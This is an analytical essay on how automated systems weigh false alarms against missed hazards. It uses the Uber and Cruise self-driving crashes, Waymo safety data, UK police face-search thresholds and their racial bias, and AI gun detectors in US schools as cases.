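The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules increased the impact speed and the risk of death. The car was already slowing gently for a planned turn when it recognized the emergency at 43.2 mph, and it covered about 22 metres before the impact at 39 mph. The table shows how fast it would have been going after the same 22 metres if it had braked at once. The last column estimates the risk of death for a 49-year-old, Herzberg's age, using the accident model from Gamerdinger and colleagues'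 safety metric.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact | Estimated risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph | 31% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | 14% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph | 2% |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 18 mph | 1% |
| 9 m/s² immediately | Stops 1 to 2 metres short | None |

This idealised calculation assumes that the brakes respond instantly, that the car is not already slowing, and that Herzberg is in the same place when the car arrives. Real brakes take time to act. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph even under the strongest braking in the table, which is roughly what police found the car could manage on that road. But the car was already slowing gently, and adding the braking in the second row to that would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 mph.

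Removing the suppression alone would therefore have helped much less than one might expect. If the braking software limits the buildup of braking to 5 m/s³, the car loses 2.5t² metres per second after t seconds, which is only about 6 mph in the first second. The limit keeps the ride comfortable, but here it accounted for most of the difference between a collision at 39 mph and one at 18 mph.

The labels may have mattered more than either rule. The car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, and braking within both of Uber's limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres. If the software had detected by then that Herzberg was crossing, the car could have stopped in time without anything Uber defined as an emergency.

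The car also had automatic emergency braking from Volvo, its manufacturer, but Uber had switched it off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give priority to either system. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of the simulations, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

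### The operator as a safety measure

All these rules relied on the operator in the driver's seat. She was looking down towards her mobile phone from 6 seconds until about 1 second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She had looked down in that direction for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe.

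That conclusion doesn't make suppression a good rule. An attentive operator would have reacted to Herzberg well before the last 1.2 seconds. Anyone who first noticed the danger when suppression began would have had almost no chance of reacting in time, because drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to the engineering report on the Cruise crash. Uber also had evidence that operators were not always attentive. In the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, even though it checked the videos infrequently. In late 2017, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

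After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and made the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed and treated jaywalking as a possible goal. Uber also kept Volvo's system switched on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash.

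Uber reported that ending suppression had not increased false alarms. If so, the old rule had brought little benefit. However, the new tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, while the cars in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph. The tests therefore don't show how often the car would have braked needlessly on faster roads. The NTSB (2019) later urged Arizona to require companies that test self-driving cars to show how they would prevent crashes or reduce their severity. A company meeting that requirement would have to treat some collisions as worse than others.

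### Why the Cruise car moved again

Cruise (2024) commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to analyze the San Francisco crash and published a partly redacted version of the analysis. A woman was crossing the street against the signal on the evening of October 2, 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and the impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. Less than a second after she landed, the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph.

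By then its software was recognizing her as a pedestrian only intermittently. The car braked because something was in the road ahead, and Cruise had designed it to treat an unidentified object as though it might be a person. This was nearly the opposite of Uber's rule for "other", and a much better choice when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. But the car sent its first braking command only 0.25 seconds before the impact, and braking reduced its speed by half a mile per hour.

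Investigators and experts disagree about how much more the car could have done. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, and wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable. But it also calculated that the car would have stopped in time if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, emphasizes this point and adds that the danger was visible before then. The car had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would cross its own path. Its predictions were therefore scored egocentrically, with no weight given to a collision between two other road users until it sent one of them into the car's lane.

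The car's response after the impact was much less excusable. Cruise's software ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure somebody and chose the car's response accordingly. It estimated the location of an impact from where it had been tracking objects just beforehand. The woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car. Side impacts triggered a milder response than frontal ones, so the car was to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying there.

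The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. It stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It then stopped again because her body was interfering with one of the wheels, and the software registered the difference in wheel speeds as a fault. Her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout.

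Moving out of traffic makes sense because another vehicle might hit a stopped car, and Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had been causing congestion and getting in the way of emergency services. A false alarm would have meant blocking a lane when nobody was underneath the car. If dragging a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane until somebody can check, the car should move only if the chance that a person is underneath is below about 0.1%. The car had just hit something it had labelled a pedestrian 0.3 seconds earlier, so no sensible estimate could have been that low.

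Apparently the software never made this comparison. As Exponent describes it, the car picked a location for the impact on poor evidence and acted on it. A rule that weighed the harm of each possible error would still have accounted for a frontal impact. Unlike the car in Tempe, this one could also easily have gotten more information from remote staff, who connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, while it was already moving, and could see and hear that something was wrong. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission before it moved at all. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

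Cruise's managers then made a similar mistake by focusing on the wrong harm. The law firm Cruise hired to review its response found them "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car, not the Nissan, had caused the accident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise acknowledges that this was partly because the department said the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise said it had meant to show regulators the full video, but conceded that its staff had not pointed out the dragging and that poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it.

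### How regulators treat needless braking

When the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, the United States had no mandatory standard for automatic emergency braking, so each company could decide how readily its cars should brake. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre to avoid false alarms may be technically reasonable, but it objected to doing so without an adequate backup and to the rule against braking only to make a crash less severe.

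The federal standard for emergency braking that NHTSA issued in 2024 limits both missed pedestrians and false alarms. In the pedestrian tests, a car has to stop without touching a dummy, in daylight and in darkness. In the false-alarm tests, the car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars, and the system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking. A false alarm with gentler braking would still pass. The limit is about a third of the maximum braking that Uber allowed in Tempe.

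These tests rule out systems that brake for everything, but they do not limit how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. By the 3/n rule, even 300 clean runs over the plate would be compatible with a false alarm on one run in 100, and they would not test the car's response to shadows, plastic bags or steam. The pedestrian tests also count touching the dummy at 5 mph as the same failure as hitting it at 40. That errs on the side of safety for a pass mark, but if an engineer used it as a cost matrix, braking would not reduce the penalty once a collision had become unavoidable.

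### The record of driverless cars since then

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco show how particular rules failed, but not how often driverless cars hurt people. The largest body of evidence on that comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect if humans had driven the same distance in the same areas.

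| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 |

These figures include injuries to anyone involved in the crash. Waymo says it chose this measure because one centred on its own passengers could miss people hurt outside the car. This measure therefore avoids the main weakness of counting airbag deployments.

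The difference for pedestrians is too large to be chance. With only seven crashes, the true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as 14, which is still far below the expected 93. The expected figure was adjusted upward because the police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. Without that adjustment it would be about 63, and Waymo's cars would still have had 89% fewer. A more serious limitation is that a bruise and a death each count as one injury crash. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries overall, but it doesn't give a separate figure for pedestrians.

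Independent researchers have reached broadly similar conclusions about crashes in general. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports of individual crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the study found 81% fewer injury crashes, and the overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose president says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

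The same study offers some evidence about false alarms. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers. One would expect the opposite if Waymo had protected pedestrians by making its cars brake needlessly. Some of those crashes may still have followed needless braking, and the figure doesn't count abrupt stops that annoyed passengers or held up traffic without causing a crash. But it is good evidence that the cars' low rate of pedestrian injuries was not accompanied by more rear-end collisions. Uber's designers had treated false alarms and missed hazards as a trade-off at a fixed level of perception, but a car with better perception can make fewer of both errors.

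None of this shows what cost ratio Waymo uses, or that its cars handle every dangerous case well. The NTSB has opened an investigation into a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo's record also isn't evidence that other companies' cars are safe. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because it publishes its mileage voluntarily.

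## Who bears the false matches in police face searches?

British police can search the Police National Database for an unknown suspect's face, using a picture from, for example, a doorbell camera or a passer-by's phone. A violent offender may stay free if the search misses the right person, and an innocent person may become a suspect if it returns the wrong one. Both errors mainly harm third parties, but the police set the match threshold, which trades one error against the other. They raised it in autumn 2024 to reduce false matches, then reversed the change a month later.

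### How a search works

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system, the database holds about 19 million custody images (photographs police take of people they detain), and forces search it about 25,000 times a month. POST, Parliament's science office, gives a lower figure of over 16.5 million facial records. The software compares the submitted picture, called the probe, with the stored images and gives each pair a similarity score. It returns the closest faces whose scores exceed the threshold. A trained operator then compares these with the probe by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting on it.

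If the suspect isn't in the database, everyone the software returns is a false match. The person in the probe image is not directly affected, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out. The harm falls on someone with a similar custody image, who may have done nothing wrong. The database includes many people whom the police never charged, as Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*. Police also hold some of the images illegally. According to Computer Weekly, an official review put the number in the hundreds of thousands, and a former biometrics commissioner thought it was probably several million.

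### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's current algorithm, made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images. The volunteer's reference photograph was in the collection for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914. The false-positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one person.

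| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

The most prominent false match rates, 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, were measured at a threshold of 0.80. The Home Office says that the algorithm finds over 99% of true matches "at the operational setting used by police", but neither it nor the laboratory discloses that setting. Since the algorithm found 99.0% at 0.80, "over 99%" fits a lower threshold at least as well. At 0.70, about half of the searches for an absent Black person returned somebody else. Quoting the 99% and the 5.5% together as though both described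 the system in use would therefore be a mistake.

The 5.5% describes searches for Black people who aren't in the database, not the chance that a Black person in the database will come up in a search. Most, but not all, of the people these searches wrongly return belong to the same group as the person in the probe. The 5.5% is also an average across the sexes. At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

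Ratios between groups' false match rates can mislead. At a threshold of 0.80, the Black rate is nearly 140 times the white rate, but the white rate seems to be based on a single false match, and its standard error is as large as the rate itself. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 also increases the ratio, even though it makes false matches rarer for everyone and so leaves innocent people better off. At 0.70 the Black rate is only 4.4 times the white rate, but the gap between them is 39 percentage points, compared with about 5 at 0.80.

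The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top false match if the probes had the same demographic mix as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black people would make up about 25% of these false matches, compared with roughly 10% of the arrests in the calculation. Asian people would make up 31%, compared with roughly 8% of arrests, and white people 43%, compared with 82%. Part of these differences comes from the test collection, which had equal numbers of Black, Asian and white faces, so the shares of false matches in searches of the real database could be quite different.

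Real searches are also harder than the test. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, while a probe may be a blurred frame from a security camera. The national database has about 100 times as many images as the test collection, so a probe has many more chances to resemble a stranger. If every extra image carried the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.04% would rise to about 4%, and a rate of 5.5% to nearly 100%. The true increase is probably smaller, because a few easily confused faces may account for many of the errors. Even so, the test's rates can't be taken as the rates in police work.

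### One month at a higher threshold

Police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public saw them. Wilding and Boffey use internal documents to describe what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered the threshold raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but said that it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

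The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many suspects the police lost, because a possible match may be wrong and the change was meant to remove wrong ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removed over 90% of the false positives and lost fewer than 1 in 100 true matches. The police may well have lost a larger share, because a poor image lowers the score of a true match too. To judge the change, the police would have needed to know how many of the missing matches were correct.

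Figures from Scotland give a rough limit. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, Police Scotland searched the database for 3,813 images in 2023–24 and got 57 positive matches or leads, or about 1.5 per 100 searches. The lower threshold returns possible matches in 42 more searches out of every 100. Even if all 1.5 useful results came from those 42, about 27 searches would return only false matches for each useful one. If Scotland is typical, restoring the lower threshold was worthwhile only if missing a suspect is at least 27 times as bad as returning the wrong person. The true figure should be higher, because a strict threshold would still return the strongest correct matches.

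The laboratory's results give a similar figure. If half of all searches are for people who are in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds 0.4 more suspects per 100 searches and returns innocent people in 15 more searches. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 37 times as bad as a false match. Both estimates are crude, because Scottish police may not have recorded every useful match and the laboratory's photographs were too good.

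A ratio of 27 or even 100 might be reasonable, because a wrong face that an operator dismisses at a glance wastes only a few seconds of staff time, while a missed suspect may attack someone else. But the decision was weak because the police apparently compared numbers of leads instead of numbers of people helped and harmed. Leads are valuable to the forces, but someone in the database gains nothing from being one, so this was a form of egocentric scoring. Nobody outside the police and the Home Office seems to have had a chance to object on that person's behalf. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only in late November 2025 and was disappointed that officials had not told it earlier, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

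The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. That decision was easier in one respect than pausing face searches would be, because officers using live scanning stop people in the street and have less chance to look for other evidence first.

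### The case for more matches

The police can fairly reply that false negatives have victims too. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes the case of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police ran a face search using camera footage, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He is serving a life sentence. The same force found that identifying a suspect typically took minutes with a face search and around fourteen days without one. A dangerous person can do a great deal of harm in that time, and the potential victims are third parties just as much as the people in the database are.

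This is a good argument for having the system, but a weaker one for any particular threshold. The case for a lower threshold depends on the additional suspects police would identify with it and would otherwise miss or find too late. The factsheet doesn't say whether Walters's match would have cleared a higher threshold. If his score was high enough to do so, his case supports face searches but not the 2024 reversal.

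Police could also use different thresholds for different crimes. Missing a murderer does much more harm than missing a shoplifter, while the harm to an innocent person on the list may be similar or, in a murder inquiry, worse. Applied here, Elkan's rule for card payments, which adjusts the threshold to the amount at stake, would lower the threshold when an unidentified suspect is likely to attack again. A single national setting treats all crimes alike, though an operator could still distinguish between them by discarding weak matches in minor cases.

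The inspectorate that oversees the police also urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to check any images against the databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. More searching would catch some suspects whom the police now miss. But if forces currently search mainly when they expect to find the suspect in the database, the extra searches will more often be for people who aren't in it. The base rate would then fall, and there would be more false matches for each correct one.

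### How much does the human check prevent?

The other half of the reply is that a software match alone does not make anyone a suspect, because an operator and an investigating officer both check it. If they reliably reject false matches, even a very low threshold does little harm. The laboratory did not test whether they do, because human review was outside the scope of its evaluation.

The benefit of a second check depends on whether it is independent. Suppose an operator accepts 10% of false matches, and an investigating officer, judging independently, would also accept 10%. Together they would let through 1%. With 27 false matches for each useful one, the extra searches would lead police to investigate about one innocent person for every four suspects they identify. But the officer receives a match that a trained colleague has already approved. If the officer always defers to the operator,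 10% of false matches get through, and police investigate nearly three innocent people for every suspect the extra searches identify.

Comparing the faces is also difficult for people. The software has picked out the faces most like the probe from millions of others, so a false match may be a very close lookalike. Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of London's Metropolitan Police, defended the technology in the House of Lords in December 2025, saying it is "far better at spotting people than people are" (debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). If he is right, that is a reason to use the software, but also to expect little from a person who checks for its mistakes by looking at the same two pictures. Checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime is a much better safeguard than a second look at the face, because it doesn't depend on the resemblance.

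The police inspectorate examined these safeguards and published its findings in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarizes them. The inspectors found that in some cases officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Forces had also kept custody images that they should have deleted. These findings are direct evidence against the claim that trained staff always catch the errors. The article doesn't give the number of cases, so it is unclear from this source whether the failures were common.

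The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the brief change of threshold. Forces may be submitting different kinds of images, but the higher rate is no evidence that they have gone back to a stricter setting. The data regulator also found weaknesses when it audited five forces' use of facial recognition. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

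The most reassuring fact in the police's favour is that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database, but poor records make this hard to interpret. The 3/n rule applies here only if somebody would have noticed a wrongful arrest when it happened. When officers don't record that a face match led them to a suspect, a later finding that the suspect was innocent won't count against the software. Being questioned by police after a false match is also a harm, and Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people this has happened to.

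Known cases show how much the harm can vary. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its live cameras misidentified him. Officers did not arrest him, but he says they held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. CaraComp reports that another wrong match put a grandmother in jail for six months. Neither case came from a search of the Police National Database, so they don't show how often its matches lead to a wrongful arrest. But the grandmother's case shows that a cost ratio based on a few seconds of an operator's time would leave out the worst outcomes. If one false match in 10,000 led to six months in jail, it would add an average of about 26 minutes in jail to the harm from each false match.

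### What a better algorithm changes

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that every true match scored at least 3,981 and every false match at most 3,051, on a different scale from the old algorithm's. At any threshold between those scores, the system found everyone who was in the collection and returned nobody for the others, so no group did worse than another. The old algorithm could avoid all false positives only by missing about 8% of true matches.

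The new algorithm also treats groups more evenly when its threshold is low enough to produce false matches. The table compares the two algorithms at settings with similar overall rates.

| | Current algorithm, threshold 0.80 | New algorithm, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| True matches found | 99.0% | 100% |
| False positives, all | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
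| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |

The differences between groups at this setting of the new algorithm were not statistically significant. White people would have more false matches than under the old algorithm at 0.80, and Black and Asian people would have fewer.

A perfect score on 401 volunteers is still limited evidence. By the 3/n rule, counting people instead of searches, the algorithm could fail for up to about 0.7% of people. For the 60 Black women among the volunteers, the group with the highest false-positive rate under the old algorithm, the upper bound is about 5%.

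Police searches are also likely to narrow the gap between true and false scores. With 100 times as many images, the best-scoring stranger will sometimes score above 3,051, and a dark or blurred probe may bring a true match below 3,981. Once the two ranges overlap, no threshold can avoid both false matches and missed suspects. Police would again have to decide how many false matches to accept for each additional suspect found, though the number should be far lower with the better algorithm.

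The police would still make that decision. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says that the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence, but that policing can consider any later changes "as a matter of operational policy". The pressure that lowered the threshold in 2024 could therefore lower it again. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police technology. A watchdog could require forces to report, for each setting, how many searches identified the right person and how many led officers to investigate the wrong one. The figures police chiefs had in 2024, 56% and 14%, counted both outcomes as possible matches.

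## What happens after a school gun detector raises an alarm?

On October 20, 2025, a security camera outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, filmed 16-year-old Taki Allen eating Doritos with friends after football practice. Software from the company Omnilert flagged a possible gun. Staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police came anyway. Nine months earlier, the same company's software had given no warning of a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville.

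At Kenwood, the human reviewers correctly judged the alarm to be false, but it still led to a teenager being handcuffed. This differs from the main concern about human review in police face searches, which is that the reviewer will approve a wrong match.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood

Omnilert's software searches the footage from a school's existing cameras for visible firearms. As Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains, the company's own monitoring staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school district. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which gives this timeline:

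| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Allen told Griffin (2025) that he had already put the empty bag in his pocket when officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, said the incident "could easily have been fatal".

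Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and released a report in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the alert on a phone, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came as a text message, which is easy to miss while zooming in on the picture. The principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it gave the investigators no attendance logs to confirm this.

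The inspector general also found that the software had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag itself. The hand was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Omnilert's spokesperson, quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. If the hand mattered most, a phone or a wallet could cause the same error, and teaching the software to recognize snack bags would not help much.

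The inspector general concluded that the system "did not show any bias", because it looks at moving objects and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. This is weak evidence, because a detector can raise more false alarms for one group without using race as an input, for example if it identifies dark objects less accurately against dark skin in poor light. Testing for that would require comparing false alarms per hour of footage across groups, and the Banner's account of the investigation describes no such comparison. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. Even a detector with equal error rates would do unequal harm if people responded more forcefully to alerts about Black students.

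### How the response changes the sum

The cost matrix in the threshold rule has one cell for a false alarm. At Kenwood, no single number could have filled it in advance, because the cost depended on who acted on the alert. Let c_R be the cost of reviewing a false alarm, c_A the cost of sending armed police to an unarmed child, and r the share of false alarms that lead to an armed response. The average cost of a false alarm is then

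c_FP = c_R + r × c_A.

Suppose an armed response to an unarmed child is 10,000 times as bad as a wasted review, and a missed gun is 100,000 times as bad. A missed gun is then only ten times as bad as a mistaken armed response, which would be about right if one missed gun in 1,000 and one mistaken armed response in 10,000 led to a preventable death. These figures are made up and leave out the trauma of the children who survive. The table shows how the best threshold for raising an alert changes with r, assuming alerts about real guns always get through.

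| False alarms that bring armed police | Average cost of a false alarm | Threshold for raising an alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 | 1% |
| All | 10,001 | 9.1% |

The threshold varies by a factor of about 9,000, although the detector and the moral judgments stay the same. So a vendor can't choose the right threshold without knowing what the school will do with the alerts, and a school that changes its procedures may need a new threshold.

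When the gun is real, a review delays the call to the police, and the reviewer may cancel a genuine alert. Suppose reviewers wrongly cancel 5% of real guns and wrongly forward 1% of false alarms to the police, and that the delay reduces the benefit of calling the police by a tenth. Out of 100 alerts, one shows a real gun. Calling the police for all of them prevents 100,000 units of harm and causes 990,000. Reviewing first prevents 85,500 and causes about 10,000. With these figures, review turns a harmful system into a useful one. Skipping review would be better only if the chance that an alert showed a real gun were above roughly 41%.

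The published counts suggest that the real chance is far lower. Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. For every 10,000 initial flags, about 400 reached the district and fewer than 4 required notifying the police. Matthews points out that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the students' lawsuit goes too far in describing this as a false-positive rate of more than 99%.

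The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. If that had been a true probability, the assumptions above would favour calling the police at once. The chance of a gun would have been about 31% even after reviewers cancelled the alert, well above the 9.1% threshold for sending officers. If the initial chance was 1%, as the district's counts suggest, a cancellation lowers it to about 1 in 2,000. Someone who sees an uncalibrated 90% on a screen could therefore seem to have good reason to override a correct cancellation.

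By the time the alert reached the officers, it carried no sign of uncertainty. They believed they were responding to a person with a weapon and did not know that three people had already rejected the software's alert. This made a police response both more likely and more dangerous.

### The gun the cameras missed at Antioch

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria at Antioch High School, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounding another student before killing himself. The district had had a $1 million contract with Omnilert since February 2024, according to News From The States. Omnilert's system did not detect the gun before the shooting.

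The district and the company explained this differently. District officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, CNN's Amanda Musa reported. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible from the cameras' locations and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized". The system did detect the guns of police officers who arrived later.

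The two explanations have different remedies. A distant gun may still appear in the image as a few pixels with a low score, so the detector might catch it with a lower threshold or a sharper camera. If the gun never appears in the image, no threshold or training weight can help, even if the school treats a missed gun as infinitely bad. More cameras or a sensor that can find concealed weapons might help.

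Whether Antioch counts as a miss depends on which guns the count includes. If people carry 100 guns into schools, 30 of the guns appear clearly on camera, and the software detects 29 of those, it has missed about 3% of the visible guns and 71% of all the guns. The first figure is useful to an engineer improving the software, but parents need the second because a hidden gun is just as dangerous to their children. A student injured at Antioch sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the company had not adequately disclosed limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. No court has established those claims.

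### Scanners at the door

Walk-through scanners can find concealed weapons, and a false alarm usually leads to a milder response, in which a staff member takes the student aside and searches a bag. The main drawbacks are the money and time they require. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) gives an average price of about $100,000 per AI scanner, plus at least two staff per lane. Camera software costs about $3,000 per school and $100 to $300 a year per camera, with human monitoring extra.

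The Center notes that a scanner's ability to detect weapons, especially small knives, depends on its sensitivity setting. Higher sensitivity also causes more false alarms. In a school of 1,000 students, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 50 needless searches every morning, so staff have a strong incentive to turn the sensitivity down.

Evolv advertised its Express scanner as a way to avoid much of this trade-off. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects, according to Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. About 800 schools in 40 states were using it, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, accused the company of making false claims about how well the scanner could detect weapons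 and ignore harmless items. The FTC said the scanners had missed weapons in schools on several occasions while flagging personal belongings, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*.

The proposed settlement banned Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products' ability to detect weapons and let certain schools cancel their contracts. The BBC reported that the company did not admit wrongdoing.

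A school can't sensibly weigh missed weapons against false alarms when choosing a sensitivity setting unless it knows both error rates at that setting. It may accept a high sensitivity because it believes the scanner rarely stops anyone without a weapon, then find that it doesn't have the staff for the searches. It may also drop other precautions if it believes the scanner catches every weapon. KSL also found that some Utah schools valued the scanners as a deterrent. Counts of detected weapons would miss this possible benefit, since a student who leaves a gun at home never sets off an alarm.

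Counts of successes are also hard to interpret on their own. In *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, Carder (2026) mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. Finding six guns could easily justify many wasted reviews, but whether it justifies the system also depends on how many unarmed students faced armed officers and whether staff would have found the guns anyway.

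### Whose design worked?

Omnilert maintains that its system operated as designed at Kenwood because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. School officials also said at the time that the system was working as intended. This description is fair if the system consists only of the software and the company's monitoring staff, and their job is to pass on anything suspicious. The students' lawyers disagree about what the staff's job was. *Omnilert*, a page about the case from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, states that the company's reviewers "missed the error" when they forwarded the alert. If their task was to confirm that there was a gun, they did fail.

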